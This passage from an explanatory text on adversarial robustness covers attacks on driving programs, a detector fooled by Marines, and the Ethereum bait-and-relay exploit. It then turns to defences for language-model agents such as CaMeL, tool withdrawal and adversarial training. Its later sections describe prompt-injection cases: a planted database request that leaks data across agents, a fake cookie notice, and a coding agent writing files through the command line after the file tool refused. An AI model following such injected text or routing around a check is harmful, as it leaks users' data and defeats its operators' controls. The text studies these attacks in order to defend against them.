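Adding a second hostile car made every driving program easier to force into a crash. On the merging road, it nearly quadrupled the attackers' success rate against ordinary value iteration, so a test with only one hostile car would have missed most of the danger. The robust version of value iteration performed within about two percentage points of the ordinary version on the highway and worse than it when merging.

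Training on implausible scenarios can also do harm. Liu and colleagues warn that a program trained on crashes it didn't cause may become overly conservative. A car running such a program might brake whenever another vehicle came near, so a prankster could stop it as easily as the mannequin stops the delivery robot.

The penalty is a crude measure of plausibility. It treats a careful lane change the same as a reckless one, so the search would miss a weakness that appears only when another driver changes lane properly. Even if each car drives gently, the cars together may form an arrangement that would never occur on a real road. The simulations were also simple, with each car choosing among five actions, so the percentages can be used to compare the four programs but not to predict crash rates. Favouring plausible situations helps testers find faults worth repairing, but a malicious driver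 may also create implausible ones.

### Marines under a cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, describes how US Marines tested a person-detecting system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing. DARPA's engineers spent six days improving the software while the Marines walked around in front of it. The engineers then put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it without being detected. The Marines made no attempt to look plausible as they approached.

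All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and another disguised himself as a fir tree.

The system was trained on people walking, and the engineers had apparently assumed that an intruder would look much the same. A human guard would have immediately noticed giggling coming from a box. The Marines also had an advantage over most intruders because they had supplied the training examples and knew what those examples covered.

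Scharre's account is an anecdote about a small exercise, which he heard from a DARPA official. It lacks the measurements needed to judge the system, such as how often it detected people who walked up to it without any trick. Eight successes are too few to show that the detector was useless. A system that caught one intruder in five would miss all eight about 17% of the time if the attempts were independent, and more often if some were linked, as they were for the two Marines under one box. The story shows that such tricks can work, which the engineers evidently hadn't expected, but not how often they would.

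The Marines didn't interfere with the sensor, which presumably recorded the box accurately. Cao and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that do interfere, jamming and spoofing. Jamming degrades or stops a sensor's data, as when researchers in 2015 used bright light to blind a camera. It is close to a resource attack, because no software can recover a picture that the camera never took. Spoofing feeds the sensor false signals that arrive as ordinary readings, so it succeeds if the software accepts them without checking them against other evidence.

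### Bait for trading programs

Trading programs monitor a shared market, so anyone who can place an order can feed them input. In April 2023, someone used this to take cryptocurrency from several automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* puts the sum at about $25 million, taken within about 12 seconds. US prosecutors later accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of carrying out the attack.

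Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks. Until a transaction enters a block, it normally waits in a queue that anyone can read. Some traders run bots that search this queue for large currency purchases. When a bot finds one, it tries to buy the same currency just before the customer does and sell it just after, which is called a sandwich trade.

Many trades on Ethereum go through a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price from the amounts in it. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and 100 tokens of another kind, and keeps the product of the two amounts at 10,000. Ignoring fees, the bot first pays 100 ether and receives 50 tokens. The customer then pays 50 ether and gets only 10 tokens, where she would have got about 33 without the bot. Finally, the bot sells its 50 tokens for about 139 ether, a profit of about 39 ether.

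Now suppose that the next trade is a sale of 150 tokens, not the customer's purchase. The seller receives 150 ether, and the bot's 50 tokens are now worth only 10 ether. If the bot hadn't bought first, the seller would have received only 60 ether. The extra 90 ether he receives equals the bot's loss.

The attacker set up this reversal with bait. According to a reconstruction published soon afterwards by Flashbots, which created the software involved, he placed purchases in the public queue with no limit on the price he would accept. A buyer who will pay any price is an ideal target for a sandwich trade, so several bots committed large sums to buying ahead of him. According to the indictment, there were eight bait transactions.

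The bots were built on the assumption that the customer's purchase would stay between their own two trades. The indictment alleges that the bots had attached conditions to their purchases, so that these would go ahead only if the bait came directly after. The brothers' lawyers, in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), dispute this because the purchases went ahead without the bait. A likely explanation is that the conditions bound only the parties who assembled the original block, and the attacker assembled another one.

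### The relay's mistake

Assembling another block required a second weakness, in different software. Ethereum regularly picks a user called a validator to propose the next block. Validators deposit 32 ether, part of which they can lose for breaking the protocol. Most of them use a program called MEV-Boost to get ready-made blocks from specialists called builders. A validator who could read a block before committing to it could steal the trading strategies inside. An intermediary called a relay therefore shows the validator only a short summary, the header, and releases the rest of the block after the validator signs it.

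The attacker had registered a validator on 16 March, about two weeks earlier. When its turn came, the following happened:

1. The bots sent their sandwich trades, with the bait in the middle, to a builder, who put them into a block and passed it to a relay.
2. The attacker asked the relay for the header, replaced two of its fields with zeros, and signed this invalid version.
3. The relay confirmed that the signature was correct but did not check whether the header was valid. It tried to publish the block, and the network rejected it.
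4. The relay sent the attacker the full contents anyway.
5. The attacker built a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the same currencies. The network accepted this block.

A validator who publishes an altered block usually has to compete with the relay's version, which starts spreading earlier. In this case the zeros had made the relay's version unusable. The German news site BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports that the network expelled the validator for signing two blocks in the same turn, a small penalty compared with the gain.

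The evidence for this sequence is strong because the blockchain is public and the trial evidence broadly matched Flashbots' reconstruction. The size of the loss is less certain, since Flashbots put it at about $20 million, not $25 million. The defence also disputes the prosecutors' claim that the currencies the bots bought were rarely traded.

### Which part is weakness exploitation?

The bait is the clearest example. It reached the bots through the public queue they were built to read, and they responded as their programmers intended. A person might have suspected that an offer to buy at any price was a trap, but the bots apparently had no rule for detecting one.

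The prosecutors wrote of "tampering" with the block, but the brothers' lawyers note that the indictment does not accuse them of altering the bots' code. The attacker did not rewrite the relay's software either. He sent the relay an ordinary type of message that it handled badly, so this step was also weakness exploitation, this time of the relay. The flaw was a missing check, a conventional bug much like the unprotected number in the Ariane rocket's software.

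Neither step would have been enough alone. The bots would probably have profited from the bait if the relay had kept the block secret, and the attacker could have taken little through the open relay if the bots had risked only small sums. However, bait can work without a faulty relay. The defence motion cites a 2021 case, reported by CoinDesk, in which a trader "poisoned" such bots and made $250,000 in profit. He had created a token that behaved normally for him but delivered only a tenth of the amount when anyone else traded it.

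Developers released a repair for the relay less than eleven hours after the attack. A relay now hands over a block's contents only after it has successfully published the block. The developers also found that a validator could request a block so late that its turn ran out, and still see what was inside. They set a cut-off of two seconds for requests, then raised it to three after honest validators began missing their turns. Flashbots explains that a relay can't distinguish an honest late request from a malicious one, so any cut-off strict enough to stop every attacker would also shut out some honest users. Flashbots left it to the bots' owners to decide whether to keep betting large sums on a stranger's order, and urged them to reconsider their risks.

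### From indictment to acquittal

In May 2024, the Justice Department announced charges of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors argued that the brothers fraudulently used a false signature to gain access to private transactions, then took other people's money. They cited months of planning, shell companies, and online searches about extradition and money laundering as signs that the brothers knew they were doing wrong.

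The defence answered that fraud requires a false statement and that the brothers had made none to the bots or their owners. It said the bots lost money on their own trades, which were attempts to profit at other users' expense. It also argued that the brothers had no fair warning, because the software was public, no terms of use set out what validators owed to traders, and no court had applied the fraud law to anything similar. The brothers' lawyers expressly did not claim that whatever the code permits is legal.

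In July 2025 Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the case. She held that the novelty of the charges did not make them unconstitutional, and said she needed more facts about fair warning (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial*, 2025). The trial that autumn was partly about what an "honest" validator promises. Coin Center (2025), a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, argued in a brief that honest validation is a mathematical check, not a legal or moral duty. The jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025).

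Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 because the government had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could have affected the victim's decision. She considered the bait and the relay separately. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the bait transactions carried no promise of a place in any particular block, and that the blockchain carried them out less than a minute later. The government had also not shown that the signature amounted to a promise to publish a valid block. By signing, a validator might only be agreeing to propose the block or pay a penalty.

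BTC-ECHO reports that the court had a further reason to conclude that nobody had been deceived. The relay never checked the false fields, so the falsehood in them could not have influenced what it did. The attacker exploited that same missing check, and an engineer would count it as the cause of the failure.

The judge also compared the bait with spoofing, in which a trader places orders he means to cancel so that others see demand that isn't there. Spoofing can be fraud on a regulated market because the market's rules forbid it, but Ethereum had no comparable rules binding the brothers. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules might have led to a different result. The ruling covers only the charges and the evidence at trial. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes the judge as leaving open whether the conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. The Supreme Court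 held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government can't appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury fails to agree, so the acquittal should end this prosecution.

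## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and failing safely

A developer can't prepare an agent for every situation somebody might stage, but she can limit the harm when the agent handles one badly. The robotaxis that stood still with a traffic cone on the bonnet failed to finish their journeys, but they avoided driving with a loose object. Defences of this sort leave the weakness in place but keep the agent away from it, try to detect when somebody is exploiting it, or limit what the agent can do wrong.

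### Restricting where the agent operates

Makers of self-driving vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to drive itself. These may include a mapped area, certain types of road, a top speed, and limits on weather and light. If the delivery company allows its robot only on pavements at least two metres wide, in daylight and above freezing, an attacker can no longer use a weakness that appears only in the dark or on ice. The restriction removes those situations from $A$, the set he can bring about.

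The restriction works only for conditions that somebody thought to write down. Ariane 5's navigation software was designed for the speeds of Ariane 4, but this limit was missing from its specification. Similarly, a mannequin on a wide pavement at noon is inside the robot's domain, so the restriction doesn't exclude it. The robot also has to notice when it leaves the domain and respond. An attacker can force it to turn back or stop by narrowing the pavement with a row of litter bins.

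### Rejecting malformed input

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which messages are valid. The company might require every command to its robots to consist of the word GO, a four-digit house number and a six-digit order number, separated by single spaces, as in "GO 0042 918273". A small program called a parser checks the whole message before any other code uses it, and rejects it if any character is out of place. Only $10^{10}$ of the about $5 \times 10^{33}$ possible 14-byte strings are valid commands, so an attacker trying to drive the software into a weird state has far fewer inputs to work with, and the developer can test the extreme values. The relay in the Ethereum attack lacked a check of this kind.

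A valid command can still be harmful, for example if it names the wrong house. Strict rules also help little with pictures, because any grid of brightness values is a valid picture, or with email, because no grammar separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

A developer can, however, require a language model's output to follow a grammar before it reaches the rest of the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for programming such agents, gives the example of an email-sorting agent. An isolated model reads each message and returns one of a fixed set of tags, which the agent treats as trusted. With $n$ tags, a malicious sender can influence the agent's later behaviour by at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Eight tags give the sender three bits, which is enough to get an email misfiled but not to write an instruction.

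### Scoring unfamiliar input

Where no grammar is possible, a developer can try to detect input unlike the training data. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. One widely used method, the energy score, takes the raw scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ that a network gives to its $K$ classes and combines them:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} \qquad \text{raise an alarm if } S(x) < \tau$$

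Suppose the robot's camera software has three classes: pedestrian, vehicle and street furniture. It gives an ordinary pedestrian raw scores of 8, 1 and 0, and a child in a dinosaur costume 2, $-5$ and $-6$. A network usually turns raw scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. Those differences are the same here, so the software labels both "pedestrian" with 99.9% probability. The energy scores differ, at about 8 and 2. With the threshold $\tau$ at 5, the detector raises an alarm for the child, whose score is below it, but not for the ordinary pedestrian. To set $\tau$, the developer runs the detector on normal pictures and chooses a value that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 1%.

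The method relies on trained networks tending to give higher raw scores to the kinds of input they learned from. This isn't guaranteed for every input, and an attacker who can calculate gradients can search for one that fools the classifier and also has a high energy score. An alarm also doesn't show that an input is dangerous. The randomly moving opponents that Gleave and colleagues tried were strange but did little harm.

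### Ten thousand alarms

Attacks are usually rare, and this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose the fleet receives 1,000,000 inputs in a month and 10 of them are attacks. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs:

$$\text{real alarms} = 10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \qquad \text{false alarms} = 999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 9{,}999.9} \approx 0.00095$$

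Fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. Staff who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 330 hours to find nine or ten attacks, and would probably stop looking closely well before they finished. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless input in 105,000.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. If attacks are the unfamiliar inputs, the detector in the example has an AUC of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but nearly all its alarms are false.

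Grouping alarms by sender can help. An attacker who tries 100 damaging inputs from one account sets off about 95 alarms, while an ordinary customer who sends 100 messages sets off one on average. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one in ten million such customers would set off ten or more. But they may not be independent, since someone who writes in a rare language may set off an alarm with every message. Grouping also doesn't help against an attacker who found the weakness on his own copy of the agent, because he sends only one input.

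### When detection can be learned

A better method would reduce the false alarms, but there are limits to what any method can learn from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat the inputs an agent meets as a mixture:

$$D = (1 - \pi)\, D_{\text{in}} + \pi\, D_{\text{out}}$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the familiar distribution, $D_{\text{out}}$ the unfamiliar one, and $\pi$ the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. The learning method sees $n$ examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ and none from $D_{\text{out}}$, and produces a detector $h_n$. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some method satisfies

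$$\mathbb{E}\,[R_D(h_n)] - \inf_{h} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every mixture under consideration. $R_D$ is the average error on the mixture, which counts both missed unfamiliar inputs and mistakes on familiar ones. The second term is the lowest error that any detector of the permitted type could approach. With enough data, in other words, the learned detector must come close to the best available one.

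They proved that this is impossible if the mixture can be anything. The problem is overlap, where the same input could come from either distribution. Whether a detector should flag such an input depends on how often it comes from each distribution, which the detector can't learn because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs. The accomplice on the pavement is an extreme case, since he looks like the pedestrians in the training pictures.

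Fang and colleagues showed that even without the overlap, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, but so many that the theorem guarantees little for a training set of realistic size.

The results are more encouraging when the range of mixtures is narrower. If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come close to the lowest error on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues expect detection of unfamiliar images to be learnable when they differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

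Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. The definition above is uniform, meaning that one rate $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every case. If the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. The practical benefit is limited because a developer may not know in advance how much data her own case requires.

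Both papers concern unfamiliar inputs that arrive from some distribution, and measure average performance. An attacker picks the input that the detector misses.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that when an input has been changed slightly, refusing to answer is not much easier than answering correctly. Suppose a detector labels a clean picture $x$ correctly, and for every picture within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct for every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

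The classifier receives an altered picture $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, that label is correct. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one the detector accepts. It will find at least one, because $x$ itself is among them. Whichever accepted picture $x'$ it finds, the label is correct, because

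$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust to $\epsilon$. Adding a detection option therefore at most doubles the size of change a system can cope with, unless extra computing power can make classifiers more robust. That exception matters because the search through nearby pictures would take far too long to run on a real network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, currently limits robust classifiers.

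The theorem gives a way to check claims about detectors. One paper claimed that its detector had 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 on a standard set of small pictures. The theorem implies that there would then be a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, when the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a similar leap. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who knew about the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had earlier examined ten detectors and found that many missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know which defence he faced.

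The proof works only if the measure of distance obeys the inequality above. The usual measure for stickers, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't apply to the altered stop signs. It also doesn't apply to the mannequin, which isn't a slightly altered version of anything.

### A simple controller in reserve

When an agent's judgement may be unreliable, it needs a fallback. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller without trusting it. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally drives. A simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, can only perform a basic action such as braking. A switching rule determines which controller acts.

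Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the agent safe indefinitely. Let $N(s, a)$ be every state the agent could be in at the next check if it is now in state $s$ and takes the complex controller's action $a$. The rule allows $a$ only if

$$N(s, a) \subseteq R$$

and otherwise hands over to the simple controller. An agent that starts in $R$ then stays there, because the rule blocks any action that might take it out and the simple controller's own actions keep it in. The intermediate states between checks have to be safe as well.

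Suppose the robot travels at no more than $v = 2$ metres per second, brakes at $b = 1$ metre per second squared, and checks every $t = 0.5$ seconds for a fixed obstacle ahead. The distance it needs is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 1 + 2 = 3 \text{ metres}$$

If the obstacle is nearer than that, the robot brakes. Nobody has to recognise an attack for this to work. The robot will not hit the obstacle even if an attacker completely controls the neural network's output.

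The guarantee depends on the engineers describing the world accurately. On wet leaves that halve the braking, the robot needs 5 metres to stop, so a rule that waits until 3 metres to switch controllers will let it crash. The robot must also measure the distance correctly, and an attacker who fools a sensor that both controllers use defeats both. The switching rule and the simple controller must run on time even if the complex software crashes or takes up the processor, and the attacker must not be able to alter them. Engineers can calculate $R$ for a robot approaching a wall, but in a crowd, where somebody may step out half a metre ahead, there may be no action that is certain to be safe.

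### When stopping is the attack

If an agent's safe response is to stop, an attacker can stop it just by looking dangerous enough to set off its detector. A child's dinosaur costume would stop the robot, just as a traffic cone stopped the robotaxis.

Whether to stop on an alarm depends on the share of alarms that are real, $r$, the harm $H$ that stopping prevents when one is, and the cost $C$ of each stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

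$$rH > C$$

In the example of the million inputs, $r$ is about 1 in 1,050, so the harm must be at least 1,050 times the cost of a stop for stopping to be worthwhile. If a stop on the pavement costs \$5 in staff time and prevents a \$100,000 injury, the ratio is 20,000, and the robot should stop even though nearly every alarm is false. If the robot is crossing a tramway, where standing still has an expected cost of \$500, the ratio is only 200 and it should keep going. An attacker can deliberately set off alarms, which lowers $r$ and adds a cost each time.

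This trade-off is usually acceptable when each stop is brief and harmless and the attacker has to work for every one. Delivering a parcel late is better than running someone over. The trade-off is much worse when one event can stop the whole fleet, or when the agent needs a person's help to restart and too few people are available, as happened to Waymo's cars when the traffic lights failed. For some agents, stopping is dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and the Ariane units destroyed the rocket by shutting themselves down.

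Developers can choose a fallback that suits the situation, such as leaving the tramway before stopping or driving to the hard shoulder. This is safer but harder for the car to carry out. To reach the shoulder, the car has to judge gaps in traffic, so the fallback has its own weaknesses that an attacker can look for.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Braking works as a fallback because it happens before the damage. The company uses a language-model agent, the dispatcher, to book its deliveries. If the dispatcher emails a gate code to a stranger, no fallback can undo the disclosure. The company can prevent this by not giving the dispatcher the code, or by having other software block the email.

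Operating systems protect themselves by isolating programs and giving each only the permissions it needs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) looked for the same protections in four agents: OpenClaw, a security-focused alternative, a minimal one, and one that runs an existing agent in a restricted environment. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. They also enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so no protected layer separated the files from an attack on that code. Pirch and colleagues think well-known techniques could fix many of these faults, though some of the agents' abilities remain insecure by design.

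Where a check is placed matters as much as what it checks for. When Li and colleagues tested coding agents, an agent could use the command line to make a file write that the file tool had refused, because only the file tool contained the check. They apply an old computer security standard that requires a check to be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering, and open to verification, and a rule written into a model's instructions meets none of these requirements.

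A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and services, but even a well-built one can't detect when an allowed service is being misused. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send out secrets in a plausible email. Preventing this requires checking each action based on where its contents came from.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

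CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines such checks with a division of labour between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but nothing from outside, and writes a complete program for the task. If a member of staff asks the dispatcher to book a delivery from the latest email, the program might be:

```
email = read_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find the delivery address", email)
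book_delivery(address)
```

The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. If the email also contains a request for the list of customers, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the worst it can do is return a bad address. The program contains no step that sends the list, and nothing in the email can add one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes this guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information fix the possible sequences of tool calls. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the program runs, but can't create a new branch. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and checks it against security policies. For example, a policy might forbid the agent from emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

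CaMeL leaves more tasks unfinished because the privileged model has to plan before it has seen any of the data, and a policy may block a step the task needs. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports results for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL cut successful attacks from 30.7% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.5% to 30.0%.

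CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks that several agents share, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched the security policies off, so these reductions come from planning in advance. The policies can lower completion by much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, in which two models completed 67% and 71% with the policies off, and both completed 37.5% with them on. That comparison also comes from the developers of a competing agent, and with so few tasks the margin of error is more than 20 points either way.

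Some tasks can't be done if instructions are strictly separated from data. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's bank details on a website and send \$50, the agent has to rely on untrusted text for where to send the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to use a new service from instructions on a web page, and treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem.

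Newer designs relax the separation. Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tests its program on simulated tools before using real ones. The program may declare chosen pieces of outside data trusted, but the privileged model makes those declarations before it sees any outside data. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, and 2 of 1,296 attacked runs ended in a security failure. *ATrust* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a narrow set of trusted information and adds what the task turns out to need. Across ten combinations of model and benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.18% to 4.48% of the time, and in eight of the ten the agent completed more tasks than an undefended one. These success rates were measured against particular attacks. At the 4.48% rate, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts if the attempts were independent.

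### Withdrawing tools after reading

A simpler way to get a guarantee is to take tools away from an agent once it has read something untrusted. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the user's account number. If the agent loses the ability to open web pages when it reads the email, it cannot follow the injected instruction.

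Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a computer-checked proof that this works under stated conditions. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if

$$\text{leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \text{leaks}(\text{reference})$$

so an injection must not reveal anything the plan could not have revealed anyway. An assistant whose job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes this test even if an injection makes it send the calendar. It fails if an injection makes it add a password-reset code.

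Under the theorem, an agent is secure if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, an injection in the email can act before the tool is gone. The proof assumes that trusted software fixes the plan beforehand, that each injection triggers a single call, and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on secrets. It also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing.

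This restriction also prevents the agent from completing some tasks, such as replying to an email when reading it removes the power to send. Dongol notes that software which refused every action would pass the test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately. They can let the user approve a message after the agent has read the email, but she has to approve the exact text. If she approves only "the next email", an injected instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval, and the system then blocks her real reply because the approval is used up.

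### What remains exposed

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. Each used CaMeL. A planted entry in the database contained a request to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary, including the planted request, into its message to the sending agent. That agent treated the message as its user's instructions and planned an extra email to the attacker.

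The fix is to pass instructions and data through separate channels. In tests with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% of the time when it protected each agent individually, and in none of 949 attempts with separate channels. The separate channels lowered task completion on the industrial benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average.

An attacker can also choose which of a plan's existing branches the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and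 57% in at least one of five attempts.

Plans for web browser tasks nearly always include a step for dealing with cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen located the fake button, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without leaving its plan. Checking the button against the page's underlying code stopped the trick in one type of advertisement but not in another. They also used a second model to confirm the button, but it couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking harmless tasks.

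False information can do harm even in a plan with no branches. If a thief emails the dispatcher a customer's order number with his own address, the three-line program will read the address and book the delivery as planned. The company could detect the fraud by comparing the address with the one on the customer's account.

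## Training agents to withstand attack

Emergency braking and restricted plans limit the damage from a weakness without removing it. A developer who learns about the mannequin can try to remove the weakness by putting mannequins on the practice pavement until the robot learns to steer round them. The attacker may then use a cardboard cut-out. Ideally, training would also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but so far researchers have only partly achieved this.

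### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on its examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has changed each example in the most damaging way available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

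Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is a training input with correct answer $y$, $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $L$ is the loss. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker choosing the change that raises the loss most, and the minimum outside represents the developer choosing the parameters that keep that worst-case loss lowest. Suppose one choice of parameters gives the robot's camera software a loss of 0.01 on ordinary pictures and 0.90 on the worst altered ones, while another gives 0.03 and 0.20. Ordinary training would pick the first because its loss on ordinary pictures is lower, and adversarial training would pick the second because its loss on the worst altered pictures is lower.

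Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it in a loop:

1. Take some ordinary examples and hold the parameters fixed.
2. For each example, search $S$ for the change that raises the loss most, usually with the projected-gradient method.
3. Hold the altered examples fixed and adjust the parameters so that the model answers them correctly.
4. Attack the adjusted model afresh, and repeat.

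The attacks have to be new because the old ones no longer show where the adjusted model is weak. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of this kind in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models that classify text, for instance as spam or legitimate mail. Their attacker added ten tokens to the end of each text. In every round they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attacker's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

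### Attacks that the training leaves out

If the maximum loss is small for every example, no change in $S$ can do much harm to those examples. But the search in step 2 may miss the most damaging change, so a low loss may only mean that the search was weak. To check this for pictures, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several examples. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. There is no comparable evidence for text, where gradient searches are much less reliable.

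Even a perfect search would cover only $S$, which the developer has to choose. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list in advance all the ways of rewording a harmful request. It compares the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

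Howe and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to resist hostile text at the end of a message would also resist it elsewhere. When the text came 90% of the way through the message, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. Training directly reduces the loss only on the sampled attacks, so resistance to any other attack depends on how well the model generalises from them.

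In a shared environment, the developer also has to decide how an opponent or partner may behave, because an attacker with no restrictions may simply sabotage the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this problem in a game where players gain by collecting coins. An ordinary attacker learned to collect none, and every victim scored zero, so the attack revealed none of their weaknesses. Attackers trained with a method that avoids such sabotage did find weaknesses, and training against them produced more robust players.

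An attacker can also be too weak to teach the victim much. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, an attacker whose reward is simply the opposite of the robot's may stop improving, and the robot then adapts too closely to a weak opponent.

### A guarantee within a radius

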